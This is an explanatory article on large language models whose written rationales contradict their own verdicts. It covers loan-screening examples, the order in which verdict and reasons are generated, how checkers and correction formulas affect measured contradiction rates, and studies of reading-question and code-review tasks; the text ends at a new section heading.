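# When a language model's explanation contradicts its own verdict

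## What counts as a contradiction, and how it is detected

Companies and researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for routine judgments such as sorting messages, grading essays, reviewing code, screening applications and scoring the output of other models. The model gives a *verdict*, a short answer such as a label, score or choice that other software can act on. The prompt commonly also asks for a *rationale*, a few sentences of reasons, because people who have to trust or contest the verdict want to know its grounds. The two usually agree, but sometimes the rationale supports a different verdict from the one given, and then it is unclear what the reasons had to do with the decision.

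In an invented case, a courier asks a credit union for $9,000 to replace a van. The file shows six years with one employer and little existing debt, but also two missed card payments last spring and an unpaid court judgment. The credit union's guidance treats the missed payments and the judgment as grounds for refusal, with some room for discretion. A model processes the file three times. The first output is "reject", but its rationale cites the steady income and low debt and concludes that the courier can comfortably afford the loan and should get it. The second is "accept", with a rationale that lists only the missed payments and the court judgment. The third is "reject", on the ground that the application "has a number of features relevant to the guidance".

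A *contradiction* is a rationale that, read on its own, supports a different verdict from the one given. Examples are a rejection whose rationale supports approval and an acceptance whose rationale lists only disqualifying facts. An *unsupported verdict* is one whose rationale is too vague, mixed or incomplete to support it or any other verdict. For example, the rationale might only mention "a number of features".

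Now suppose the model accepts the application and writes that the courier missed two payments while in hospital, paid both within a month, and has six years of reliable income, which counts for more. This explanation is consistent with the verdict because it includes the missed payments but gives reasons for acceptance that outweigh them. Any method that only counts unfavourable remarks will get such cases wrong.

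An explanation can contradict a verdict whether or not the verdict is right. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had to decide whether a grader's assessment was correct. The model rejected the grader's claim in its rationale but still gave the right verdict, that the assessment was correct. The researchers classified rationales only where the verdict was wrong, so they did not classify this one.

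### The order of writing

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text it has produced so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the step, so each token is produced before any of the text that follows it exists.

In *verdict-first* output, the label depends only on the loan file and the instructions, and the rationale then depends on the file, the instructions and the label, so the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. In *rationale-first* output, the model writes the reasons before the label, so they can influence it. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which trains models on patient records, describes the two orders as record, label, rationale and record, rationale,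 label. It also notes that putting the rationale first makes the prediction depend on a generated explanation that may be wrong.

The order of the fields a prompt requests can determine whether a model writes its verdict before or after its explanation. One of the judging prompts in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) requires a form with two fields, "criteria_met" followed by "explanation". A reader might suppose that the explanation led to the verdict, although the model wrote the verdict first.

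Two kinds of model complicate the distinction between verdict-first and rationale-first explanations. Reasoning models write a long working, the *reasoning trace*, before their visible answer. The trace is a rationale-first explanation, while any explanation added after the verdict is verdict-first. A few other models, called diffusion language models, fill in a whole stretch of text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tracked one of them, LLaDA-8B, on a fact-checking task and found that it settled the verdict within the first few passes, whether the prompt asked for the verdict before or after the justification.

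Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing in matched formats: choice only, choice then explanation, and explanation then choice. Asking for the explanation first changed between 20.6% and 35.3% of the choices, depending on the model. Asking for it afterwards left choices nearly unchanged in two of the models. The third model's choices changed more, but the explanation can't have caused this because it came after the choice. The cause might have been the request for an explanation, which was already in the prompt, or chance, since every run was a fresh random sample.

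Reasons can steer a verdict, but they don't always. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. The answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model generated another 760 tokens on average.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. A simple linear test on the models' internal activations just before the reasoning began could predict the final answer well on most tasks. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help the models most. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots changed no more than a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. On one task, spotting anachronisms,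 the models could do without their own reasoning, yet inserting reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer flipped more than half of the answers in every model.

### Agreement and faithfulness

A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. Suppose the model turned the courier down because of his postcode and then wrote about the missed payments. The rationale would agree with the verdict but be unfaithful, and nobody could tell from the output. This can easily happen when the model writes its verdict first, because the most likely continuation of "reject" is a set of reasons for rejecting. Some explanations would support either verdict equally well. Zhao and Daumé measure this defect in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* with a score they call PEX consistency. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. It is also weak evidence of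 correctness, because the readers in the next part of this section could usually infer a model's verdict from its rationale even when the verdict was wrong.

A contradiction proves more, though only about the output that contains it. If the software recorded both the rationale and the verdict correctly, the reasons as stated did not lead to that verdict. The model may never have used them, or something else may have overridden them. It may even have counted six years of steady work *against* the courier, in which case the text misreports how that fact counted. The contradiction doesn't show whether the rationale or the verdict is wrong, or whether the same model's other rationales are faithful. It also doesn't identify the computation behind the verdict. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* notes of its own data that the stated rationale cannot settle that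 question.

### Ways of checking

A *checker* has to decide whether each rationale supports its verdict. The checker may be a person, a set of rules, a classifier or a second language model.

Researchers usually check other ways of detecting contradictions against human reading. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models that compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose one or declared a tie. Human readers saw a model's rationale without the original instruction or the responses, and named the preference it expressed. When two people read the same rationale, they agreed 92% of the time. Readers should not see the model's verdict, because it can influence their labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested a model judge against human labels on a different question, showed labellers the judge's verdict and acknowledges that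 this biases their labels toward it. Readers do need to know the decision rule, however. They can tell that "two missed payments" supports refusal only if they know how the credit union treats missed payments.

A simple rule, such as searching a rationale for the phrase "meets the requirement", takes little compute but easily fails when the text contains negation or a change of mind. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) gives the example of a model that backs down under pressure with "it's not Mars, it's Venus". A search for the right answer, Mars, finds the word and marks the reply correct.

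Rules also extract the verdict, and errors in this step can create contradictions that no model wrote. Aamir and Bin Adil had a judge model label answers to trivia questions as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their first run on a small model produced 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT, and put the model's initial accuracy at 100%. They knew these figures were impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model was plainly wrong. The parser searched for the string CORRECT first, so it counted INCORRECT labels as CORRECT. They fixed the bug by matching whole words and checking for INCORRECT first.

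If a system that also stores reasons has the same bug, it will record criticisms such as "INCORRECT, it names the wrong planet" with the label CORRECT. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) guards against this confusion and returns "undefined" when it finds no verdict, though judging by its description, the last-resort rule could still read "not correct" as "correct". Reading a few dozen raw outputs by eye is a sensible precaution before counting contradictions.

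A text *entails* a statement if somebody who accepts the text would conclude that the statement is true. An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether a text entails a statement, rules it out, or does neither. To check the courier's case, one would give the classifier the rationale with the statement "the application should be accepted", then with "the application should be rejected", and compare the scores. If the rationale doesn't settle the verdict either way, the classifier should label both statements "neither", but a program that only picks the higher-scoring statement loses that information.

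How well a classifier detects contradictions depends heavily on the material. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an entailment classifier on rationales about whether an image was persuasive. It matched human judgement with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes) of 97.8%. In *PRIMEAPE*, the classifier that Mikhailov and colleagues used agreed with their human readers on only 72% of the models' rationales. The results probably differ because the persuasion rationales were easy. Models were given the correct label and wrote the rationales to justify a yes or a no, and three human readers agreed unanimously on 99.7% of them. The *PRIMEAPE* rationales came from judges working in several languages, with ties allowed.

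The gap between human readers and the classifier affects the count of contradictions. Mikhailov and colleagues looked separately at verdicts that went against the human preference. Human readers recovered the model's own verdict from 87% of those rationales and the correct one from 2%, while the classifier recovered them from 70% and 14%. A count based on the classifier would therefore include seven times as many rationales that argued for the correct verdict against the model's own.

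The last option is to have a second language model check for contradictions. On the persuasion rationales, GPT-5 reached 99.6%, and the smaller of two Qwen models did better than the larger, at 98.6% against 95.8%. The wording of the task matters at least as much as the choice of model. Lee and colleagues ask the model whether the text supports the conclusion that the image is persuasive, and allow only yes or no. A vague rationale should get a "no", which counts as agreement if the verdict was "unpersuasive" and as disagreement if it was "persuasive". Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, let GPT-4o answer "unclear" when it checks code reviews. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini decide separately whether any premise was false and whether the answer would follow if the premises were true. This separates the truth of the premises from their support for the answer, but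 "does not follow" covers unsupported verdicts as well as contradictions.

### What checker errors do to a rate

The *contradiction rate* is the number of contradictions divided by the number of outputs that contain both a rationale and a verdict. When contradictions are rare, even a good checker can badly distort this rate.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are true contradictions, and a checker catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 67 outputs, of which 18 are true contradictions and 49 are false alarms. The measured rate is therefore 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three in four flagged cases are wrong. If there were no contradictions, the same checker would still flag 5% of outputs.

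*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general relation. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the checker catches (here 0.90), and specificity is the share of the rest that it correctly leaves alone (here 0.95). Then:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

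true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2%, as it should be. But specificity has to be estimated from hand-labelled examples, and the corrected rate is very sensitive to it. Using 0.97 instead of 0.95 gives a corrected rate of 4.3%, while 0.93 gives a rate below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three hand-labelled examples from which to estimate specificity on one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

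*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the accuracy of a checker that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point. It identified 61 of 70 true matches and correctly rejected 91 of 94 non-matches. A contradiction checker with the same error rates would report about 49 contradictions in the example of 1,000 outputs, more than double the true number.

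A checker can also miss real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that monitors customer-service agents and misses most of the defects it is meant to find. At a sensitivity of about 0.2, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate near 50%, and a reported rate near zero is very little evidence that the true rate is low. When contradictions are rare, false alarms are usually the larger problem, and a person can remove them by reading every flagged case. In the worked example, reading the 67 flagged cases would leave the 18 real contradictions and a rate of 1.8%, which is slightly low because the checker missed two.

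A contradiction rate depends on which outputs are in the denominator. Some studies examine only wrong verdicts, so their rates are weak evidence about outputs in general. Missing verdicts also affect the rate. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a judge that wrote its explanation first, under a deliberately tight limit on its reasoning, produced no readable verdict in about 24% of cases until the researchers enforced a fixed output structure. At that rate, 1,000 requests would yield about 760 verdicts, and 20 contradictions would be 2% of the requests but 2.6% of the verdicts.

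What a contradiction rate measures depends on whether the model writes its verdict or its rationale first. If the verdict comes first, a contradiction means that the model failed to defend a label it had already written, while if the rationale comes first, it means that the model failed to follow its own argument. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing who or what checked for contradictions, and how often that checker agreed with people on the same kind of text. The rate also depends on how unclear cases are counted. When Mikhailov and colleagues' human readers read the rationales for wrong verdicts, 2% of the rationales pointed to the correct verdict and another 11% mostly drew the answer "can't tell". The contradiction rate is therefore about 2% or about 13%, depending on whether the unclear cases count as contradictions.

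## GPT-3 and its successors on reading questions, 2022 to 2023

By 2022 researchers were asking language models for reasons along with answers, mostly hoping to improve the answers. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) also checked whether the reasons supported the answers. They tested Meta's open model OPT and three OpenAI models: GPT-3, InstructGPT (GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions) and the stronger text-davinci-002.

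Each prompt contained 6 to 32 solved examples, with a short explanation before or after every answer, and the model then answered a new question in the same format. The three tasks, with 250 test questions each, were a synthetic puzzle, questions that require combining facts from two passages, and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

Ye and Durrett scored the explanations on two properties. An explanation is *factual* if it matches the text in the question, and *consistent* if it entails the answer. An inconsistent explanation can therefore either contradict the answer or merely fail to support it.

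### The synthetic puzzle

One puzzle has eight short sentences. Mary hangs out with Danielle, and James with Thomas. Christopher agrees with Kevin, and Tiffany with Matthew. Danielle and Kevin are students, while Thomas and Matthew are plumbers. The answer to "Who hangs out with a student?" is Mary, because she hangs out with Danielle, who is a student. Both facts are needed, since James also hangs out with somebody and Christopher also agrees with a student.

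The sentences are so regular that a simple program could check the explanations. It required the two halves of the explanation to concern the same person, the relation and the job to match the question, and the answer to be the person the explanation picks out. A model that gave the reasons for Mary and then answered "James" would contradict itself. If it answered "James" because Thomas is a plumber and James hangs out with Thomas, the program would also mark this inconsistent, although the explanation doesn't support anyone else. An explanation that falsely said Thomas is a student would pass as consistent with "James".

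All four models were less consistent when they wrote the explanation first:

| Model | Consistent, rationale-first | Consistent, verdict-first | Inconsistent outputs in 250 (rationale-first, verdict-first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2% | 81.2% | 132, 47 |
| GPT-3 | 64.8% | 83.2% | 88, 42 |
| InstructGPT | 64.8% | 95.2% | 88, 12 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.2% | 96.4% | 37, 9 |

Reasoning before answering produced more mismatches. A model that writes its reasons first still has to derive the answer from them, and a weak model can fail at that step. If a model has already answered "James", it only has to write an explanation that fits that answer, and it can invent a fact if the puzzle doesn't supply one.

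The factuality scores support this account. When the explanation came first, 72.8% of InstructGPT's explanations were factual, against 51.6% when the answer came first. Combined with the model's accuracy, these figures imply that about 60 of its 104 wrong explanation-first answers followed a factual explanation, while only about 9 of its 113 wrong answer-first responses contained one. Most of the other wrong answer-first responses gave false explanations, as when GPT-3 answered that Sarah "answers a pilot" because Amy is a pilot, although Amy was an engineer. Putting the answer first mostly replaced explanations that visibly contradicted a wrong answer with false explanations that agreed with it.

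It also didn't make InstructGPT more accurate. Averaged over five sets of examples, the model got 58.5% of the puzzles right when it explained first and 53.6% when it answered first.

The difference in consistency depended on how the explanations were worded. Ye and Durrett reran the task with the two halves of each explanation swapped, so that it read "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student". Consistency rose to between 97.6% and 100% for the three OpenAI models, in both orders, probably because the explanation now begins with the name that will be the answer. Even in a rationale-first output, the model has in effect chosen its answer with the first word and only needs to repeat it. A prompt that almost eliminates contradictions can also make the verdicts worse. Rationale-first accuracy fell to 50.6% for InstructGPT and from 86.9% to 75.3% for text-davinci-002.

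### Questions about two passages

The second task used an adversarial version of HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require facts from two passages. Each question came with the two relevant passages and two misleading ones, which often gave the same details about someone else. InstructGPT's explanations followed no fixed sentence pattern, so Ye and Durrett checked them by hand.

One question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT wrote that Atzerodt was born on June 12, 1835 and Johnson on December 29, 1808. It then answered "George Atzerodt", who was 26 years younger. It had found both dates correctly among passages that attached the same dates to other names, and its only mistake was in comparing them.

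A model could draw the wrong verdict from its explanation even when the explanation contained only one fact. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung et al., 2022) gives an example in which InstructGPT judged the claim "Smoke is not the source of fire". The model wrote that smoke is a result of fire, which naturally implies that the claim is true, but concluded that it was false. The negation in the claim may have caused the error, but one example can't establish that.

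On the HotpotQA questions, the effect of order on InstructGPT reversed. Its explanations were consistent in 91.2% of rationale-first outputs but only 82.0% of verdict-first ones (22 and 45 inconsistent outputs out of 250 each). That gap is too large to attribute to chance in which questions were sampled. However, each figure came from a single set of prompt examples, and another set might have given a different gap.

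A published case in which the model answered before explaining suggests how the reversal could happen. When asked where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based, InstructGPT answered "Cheshire Phoenix", which is the team's name. It then explained that DiNunno plays for the Cheshire Phoenix, which is based in Ellesmere Port. If the model had written the explanation first, it would probably have given the correct answer, "Ellesmere Port".

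A model that answers first can fit its explanation to that answer, but it doesn't always do so. On the puzzle, a false explanation needed only one wrong job or name. On HotpotQA, the examples in the prompt showed the model how to work through the passages, and following them could lead it away from a hasty answer. The results don't show that either order generally produces fewer contradictions. Later work on other kinds of model hasn't settled the question either. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and found that order affected LLaVA's answers far more than another model's. In one example, extra training led LLaVA to the correct answer in both orders, but its explanations still partly disagreed with that answer.

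### "Not certainly true" is not "false"

The third task was natural language inference, the same three-way judgment that an entailment classifier makes. Given one sentence, the model labels a second statement true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). The "contradiction" label means that the two sentences conflict, not that the model's rationale conflicts with its verdict.

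Ye and Durrett found that 98.8% of InstructGPT's verdict-first explanations on this task were consistent, and 3 in 250 were not. They didn't score rationale-first explanations because the model was much less accurate in that order (41.8% against 59.4%), so the task provides no evidence about whether order affects consistency.

A later check gave a similar result. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, Braun and Kunz (2024) asked three people to read 100 explanations that text-davinci-003, a successor to text-davinci-002, had written after its labels. The readers judged that 96.8% supported the label, and they agreed closely with one another. The material was easy because Braun and Kunz had kept only the pairs with simple grammar, less than a third of the dataset. Mismatches are also rare in later classifiers trained specifically to give labels with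 reasons.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested whether explanations on the same dataset were also faithful. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the verdict changed. In one question, an older man sweeps the ground while somebody else enters a building, and the model has to judge the statement that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B, a much newer model, chose "neither" and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model switched to "true" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Each explanation supports its verdict, but the second doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the verdict. Across 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations. They didn't measure whether the explanations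 supported the verdicts.

Explanations supported the verdict much less often in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), which used harder sentence pairs, mostly ones on which people disagree about the label. The researchers asked text-davinci-003 to give every label that a reasonable person might choose and explain each one. One researcher then read 138 explanations for a sample of 35 items, without knowing which order had produced them. The researcher was instructed to assume that each explanation's claims about the sentences were true and to judge only whether the label followed.

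In rationale-first outputs, 80.9% of explanations supported their label, compared with 81.4% in verdict-first outputs, so order made almost no difference. The explanations' format may be why. Each explanation in the examples opened with words such as "It can be true because", so the label came before its reasons even when the final list of labels came last.

Order did seem to affect which labels the model considered. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier version of the study, had the model estimate a probability for each label. The model spread its probabilities more evenly when it wrote the explanations first. Writing an argument for each label may have made it less likely to rule any out.

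Most of the difficulty was with the "false" label. Jiang and colleagues report that 67.8% of explanations for "false" supported it, compared with 88.2% for the other labels. (Their breakdown by order gives a slightly higher 70% for "false", or 40 of 57.) In a typical failure, the first sentence describes a temple to Jupiter that stood on a site in Roman times, followed by the church of Saint-Etienne in the fourth century. The model labelled "false" the statement that the church had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals during Roman times, but explained that this may or may not have been true and that the information isn't in the text.

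That explanation rules out "true" but doesn't show that the statement is false. It leaves open that the statement might be true, which supports "neither", so the output contradicts itself. If the model had written only that the text doesn't prove the statement, the verdict would have been only unsupported, because both "false" and "neither" would remain possible. Ye and Durrett give an example of the same mistake, in which GPT-3 labels a statement about a silhouette "false" because the silhouette is "not necessarily" creeping out the children.

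By one reader's judgment, the contradiction rate in that sample is therefore at most about 20%, the share of explanations that failed to support their label. The reader may also have been lenient. Jiang and colleagues print an explanation for "false" that argues the size of a commentator's following is unknown. The reader marked it as supporting the label, though it seems to have the same fault as the explanation about the temple. With only 57 explanations for "false", a few such decisions would noticeably change the rate.

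### Mismatches as a warning of wrong answers

Ye and Durrett also asked whether an inconsistent explanation was a sign of a wrong answer. They counted the outputs in which the answer was right and the explanation consistent, or the answer wrong and the explanation inconsistent. These made up 57.2% to 68.8% of InstructGPT's outputs, depending on the task and on whether the explanation or the answer came first. For text-davinci-002 on the puzzle, the share was 84.8% with the explanation first and 82.8% with the answer first.

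These percentages are hard to interpret alone because, when nearly every explanation is consistent, the overlap must be close to the model's accuracy. On the inference task, both were 62.0%. A more informative measure, calculated from the published figures, is how often InstructGPT was right with each kind of explanation. On the rationale-first puzzle, it was right in 115 of 162 outputs with a consistent explanation (71%) and in 31 of 88 with an inconsistent one (35%). On rationale-first HotpotQA, the figures were 152 of 228 (67%) and 3 of 22 (14%). An inconsistent explanation was therefore a warning sign, but rejecting every such output on the puzzle would have discarded 31 correct answers.

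Factuality was usually a better sign than consistency that an answer was correct. On the verdict-first puzzle, factuality matched accuracy in 89.6% of InstructGPT's outputs, while consistency matched it in 57.2%. Ye and Durrett therefore used factuality to decide which answers to trust. For the puzzle, they chose the first of the model's five most probable answers whose explanation didn't misstate the facts, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

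The other tasks had no exact test of factuality, so they used the share of words in the explanation that also appeared in the source text. They combined this score with the model's own confidence:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the model's list of probabilities for the possible labels, v is the overlap score, and W and b are weights fitted to labelled examples. Softmax turns the resulting numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. On the inference task, with 128 labelled examples, the adjustment raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. Adjusting the probabilities without the explanation score gave an accuracy of 65.4%.

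On HotpotQA the adjustment changed the model's confidence in each answer but not the answer itself. The aim was to let a system answer only the questions it was most likely to get right. Ye and Durrett measured this by averaging accuracy over different shares of questions answered, starting with those where the model was most confident. That score rose from 64.4 to 68.8 with 64 labelled examples. But word overlap can't detect the error about Atzerodt and Johnson, because both birth dates in that explanation appear in the passages.

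## Code reviewers that reject code they call correct

In code review, a model's verdict can block a change or let it into a product, and programmers use the rationale to decide what to repair. A programmer has nothing to repair if the model rejects a program and then explains that it works. If the model accepts a program and then lists its defects, software that reads only the verdict will let the defects through. Jin and Chen made the most direct measurement of how often such contradictions occur.

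### The experiment

The study used short Python tasks from three public collections: HumanEval (function-writing problems), MBPP (a larger set of basic exercises) and QuixBugs (a small set of algorithms with known bugs). Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, for more than 1,400 programs in all. Five models judged, without running the code, whether each program did what its description required. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

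Every model judged the programs under three prompts. The *verdict-only* prompt asked for YES or NO. The *explain* prompt asked for YES or NO and then a short explanation. The *fix* prompt asked for YES or NO and, only if the answer was NO, an explanation and a corrected program. Both the explain and fix prompts therefore put the verdict before the reasons. Under the fix prompt, a model that answers YES should write nothing more, so listing defects after a YES also violates the instructions.

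GPT-4o then checked each verdict against its rationale. It was told to judge only whether the two agreed, not whether the code was correct. It labelled each pair "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear", and recorded the direction of each contradiction.

### Counts and approximate rates

Jin and Chen's count of "inconsistent" rationales combines contradictions with unclear cases. They publish no rates, so the percentages below are estimates from their figures. HumanEval has 164 tasks and QuixBugs has 40, which gives 328 and 80 programs per prompt. The size of MBPP can be calculated from the error figures. Under the verdict-only prompt, Llama wrongly rejected 398, or 74.7%, of the correct programs, so it must have judged about 533 correct programs and as many buggy ones, 1,066 in total. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 513 of each, or 1,026 in total.

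| Model | Benchmark (programs) | Inconsistent, explain prompt | Inconsistent, fix prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval (328) | 11 (3.4%) | 17 (5.2%) |
| GPT-4o | MBPP (1,026) | 10 (1.0%) | 17 (1.7%) |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs (80) | 3 (3.8%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP (1,066) | 60 (5.6%) | 89 (8.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval (328) | 44 (13.4%) | 23 (7.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP (1,066) | 141 (13.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
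| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs (80) | 0 (0%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuixBugs (80) | 4 (5.0%) | 16 (20.0%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | QuixBugs (80) | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (22.5%) |

Asking for a fix made GPT-4o less consistent on all three benchmarks, but it made Gemini more consistent on the two larger ones. The rates for the fix prompt may be too low, because the denominator may include acceptances that came without a rationale.

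Pooling contradictions with unsupported verdicts affects Gemini's count the most. Gemini had 313 inconsistent rationales in total, of which 147 were contradictions and the other 166 were unsupported verdicts. GPT-4o had 63, and 61 of them were contradictions. Across both prompts and all three benchmarks, the contradiction rate is about 2.1% for GPT-4o, 3.3% for Llama, 5.0% for Gemini and 5.4% for Mistral.

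GPT-4o has the lowest of these rates, but it was also the checker, and models can favour explanations from their own family. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded explanations of hardware bugs, and each graded its own family's explanations more leniently, Sonnet by up to nine percentage points. That was a different grading task, but the result makes GPT-4o's ranking against the others hard to trust.

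The rates are also uncertain. Jin and Chen had the checker give a confidence score and evidence for each label so that people could audit its work, but they report no comparison with human readers. If the checker wrongly flagged 2% of sound explanations, those errors alone would account for nearly all of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions.

### Which way the contradictions ran

In 93% of its contradictions, GPT-4o rejected the program but gave favourable reasons. Gemini, Llama and Mistral mostly did the opposite, accepting the program but giving unfavourable reasons in 88%, 73% and 72% of their contradictions, respectively. Claude's contradictions were more evenly split between the two kinds. Jin and Chen conclude that GPT-4o becomes more conservative in its verdicts under the longer prompts without finding concrete reasons to reject.

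However, GPT-4o rejected almost everything. The published error rates imply that it answered NO to about 88% of programs under the two prompts, so most of its contradictions would involve a NO even if they were spread evenly over its verdicts. A fairer comparison, again an estimate from the published figures, divides the contradictions of each kind by the number of verdicts of that kind:

| Model | NO with favourable reasons | YES with unfavourable reasons |
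|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 of 2,519 rejections (2.3%) | 4 of 349 acceptances (1.1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 of 1,851 (1.0%) | 129 of 1,097 (11.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 of 2,733 (1.0%) | 72 of 215 (33%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 44 of 2,174 (2.0%) | 114 of 774 (15%) |

GPT-4o's lean toward contradictory rejections mostly disappears, and what remains could be chance. The other three models lean further toward them. Llama accepted only 7% of programs, and a third of those acceptances came with an argument that the program was wrong.

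The fix prompt probably accounts for some of this. A model that follows the instructions writes nothing after a YES, so the explanations that follow a YES may come disproportionately from cases where the model had found something to criticise. The checker may also have treated a minor criticism as an argument for rejection. Either way, a programmer who sees "YES" and then a reported defect still doesn't know whether to use the code.

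### Does the verdict come too early?

A natural explanation for these contradictions is that the model gives its verdict before analyzing the code, and the analysis sometimes supports the opposite verdict.

Jin and Chen's results fit early commitment but can't confirm it, because none of their prompts asked for the reasons before the verdict. If early commitment were the cause, the explanation should usually be right when it contradicts the verdict, but they don't report how often it was.

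Asking for reasons can change the verdict. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs under the verdict-only prompt, about 96 under the explain prompt and 120 under the fix prompt. The explanations came after the verdicts, so the request itself is a likelier cause than the explanations. It may have suggested that the program had a fault. If so, a contradiction could also arise when the prompt pushes the model toward NO and the model then finds no defect to describe. The effect isn't general, though, since Mistral wrongly rejected fewer HumanEval and MBPP programs under the explain prompt than under the verdict-only one.

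*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) had already tested putting the analysis before the verdict. One prompt told the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what it actually did, and compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, against 52.4% when it gave only a verdict and 11.0% when it gave a verdict, an explanation and a fix. But the new prompt also dropped the request for a fix and worded the task differently, so the improvement may not be due to the order. The study also scored models only on correct programs, so a model could score higher by accepting more programs, whether or not they were correct. Another analysis-first prompt told the model to list the requirements and check the code against each, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on MBPP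 from 63.7% to 48.3%.

Mahmud had twelve models review 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. To separate the effect of order from that of wording, Mahmud tested two changes to the prompt, separately and together, on three of the models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B). One change moved the reason before the verdict, and the other told the model to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step.

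Moving the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The tracing instruction alone made the outputs about three times as long and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The two changes together raised accuracy by 13.2 points. Tracing therefore helped only when the model did it before giving a verdict.

The improvement came mainly from fewer false rejections. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 58.8% of the correct modules under the standard prompt and 19.3% with both changes. But it also accepted more of the buggy modules, 8.8% instead of 1.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, that figure rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. A team that worries more about missed bugs than false alarms might not want the changes.

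Mahmud also looked for contradictions and found that in 15 of 2,736 verdict-first responses (0.5%), the explanation concluded the opposite of the verdict. In one, Gemma 4 had to check a circuit that should output 1 when its two inputs match. It answered "correct", worked through the possible inputs, found that the circuit output 1 when they differ, and wrote that the implementation was buggy. GPT-4.1 mini rejected a valid module and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct."

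When the models traced the code and wrote their reason before the verdict, they got all 15 cases right, and none of the 2,736 responses contradicted itself. This is good evidence for early commitment, at least in these cases, because the same models reached the right verdict after doing the analysis. The prompt also told them to trace the code, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of order. It also doesn't mean that early commitment explains most of Jin and Chen's contradictions, because their checker could flag any rationale that argued against the verdict, whereas Mahmud counted only explanations that ended in the opposite conclusion.

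The order of verdict and justification may hardly matter on easier tasks. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Qwen3-8B judged 89.5% of factual claims correctly when it gave the verdict first and 88.0% when it gave the justification first. Strong models also gain little from a change of order on harder tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 97.4% on the Verilog modules with either prompt.

### Newer models that accept defects they have described

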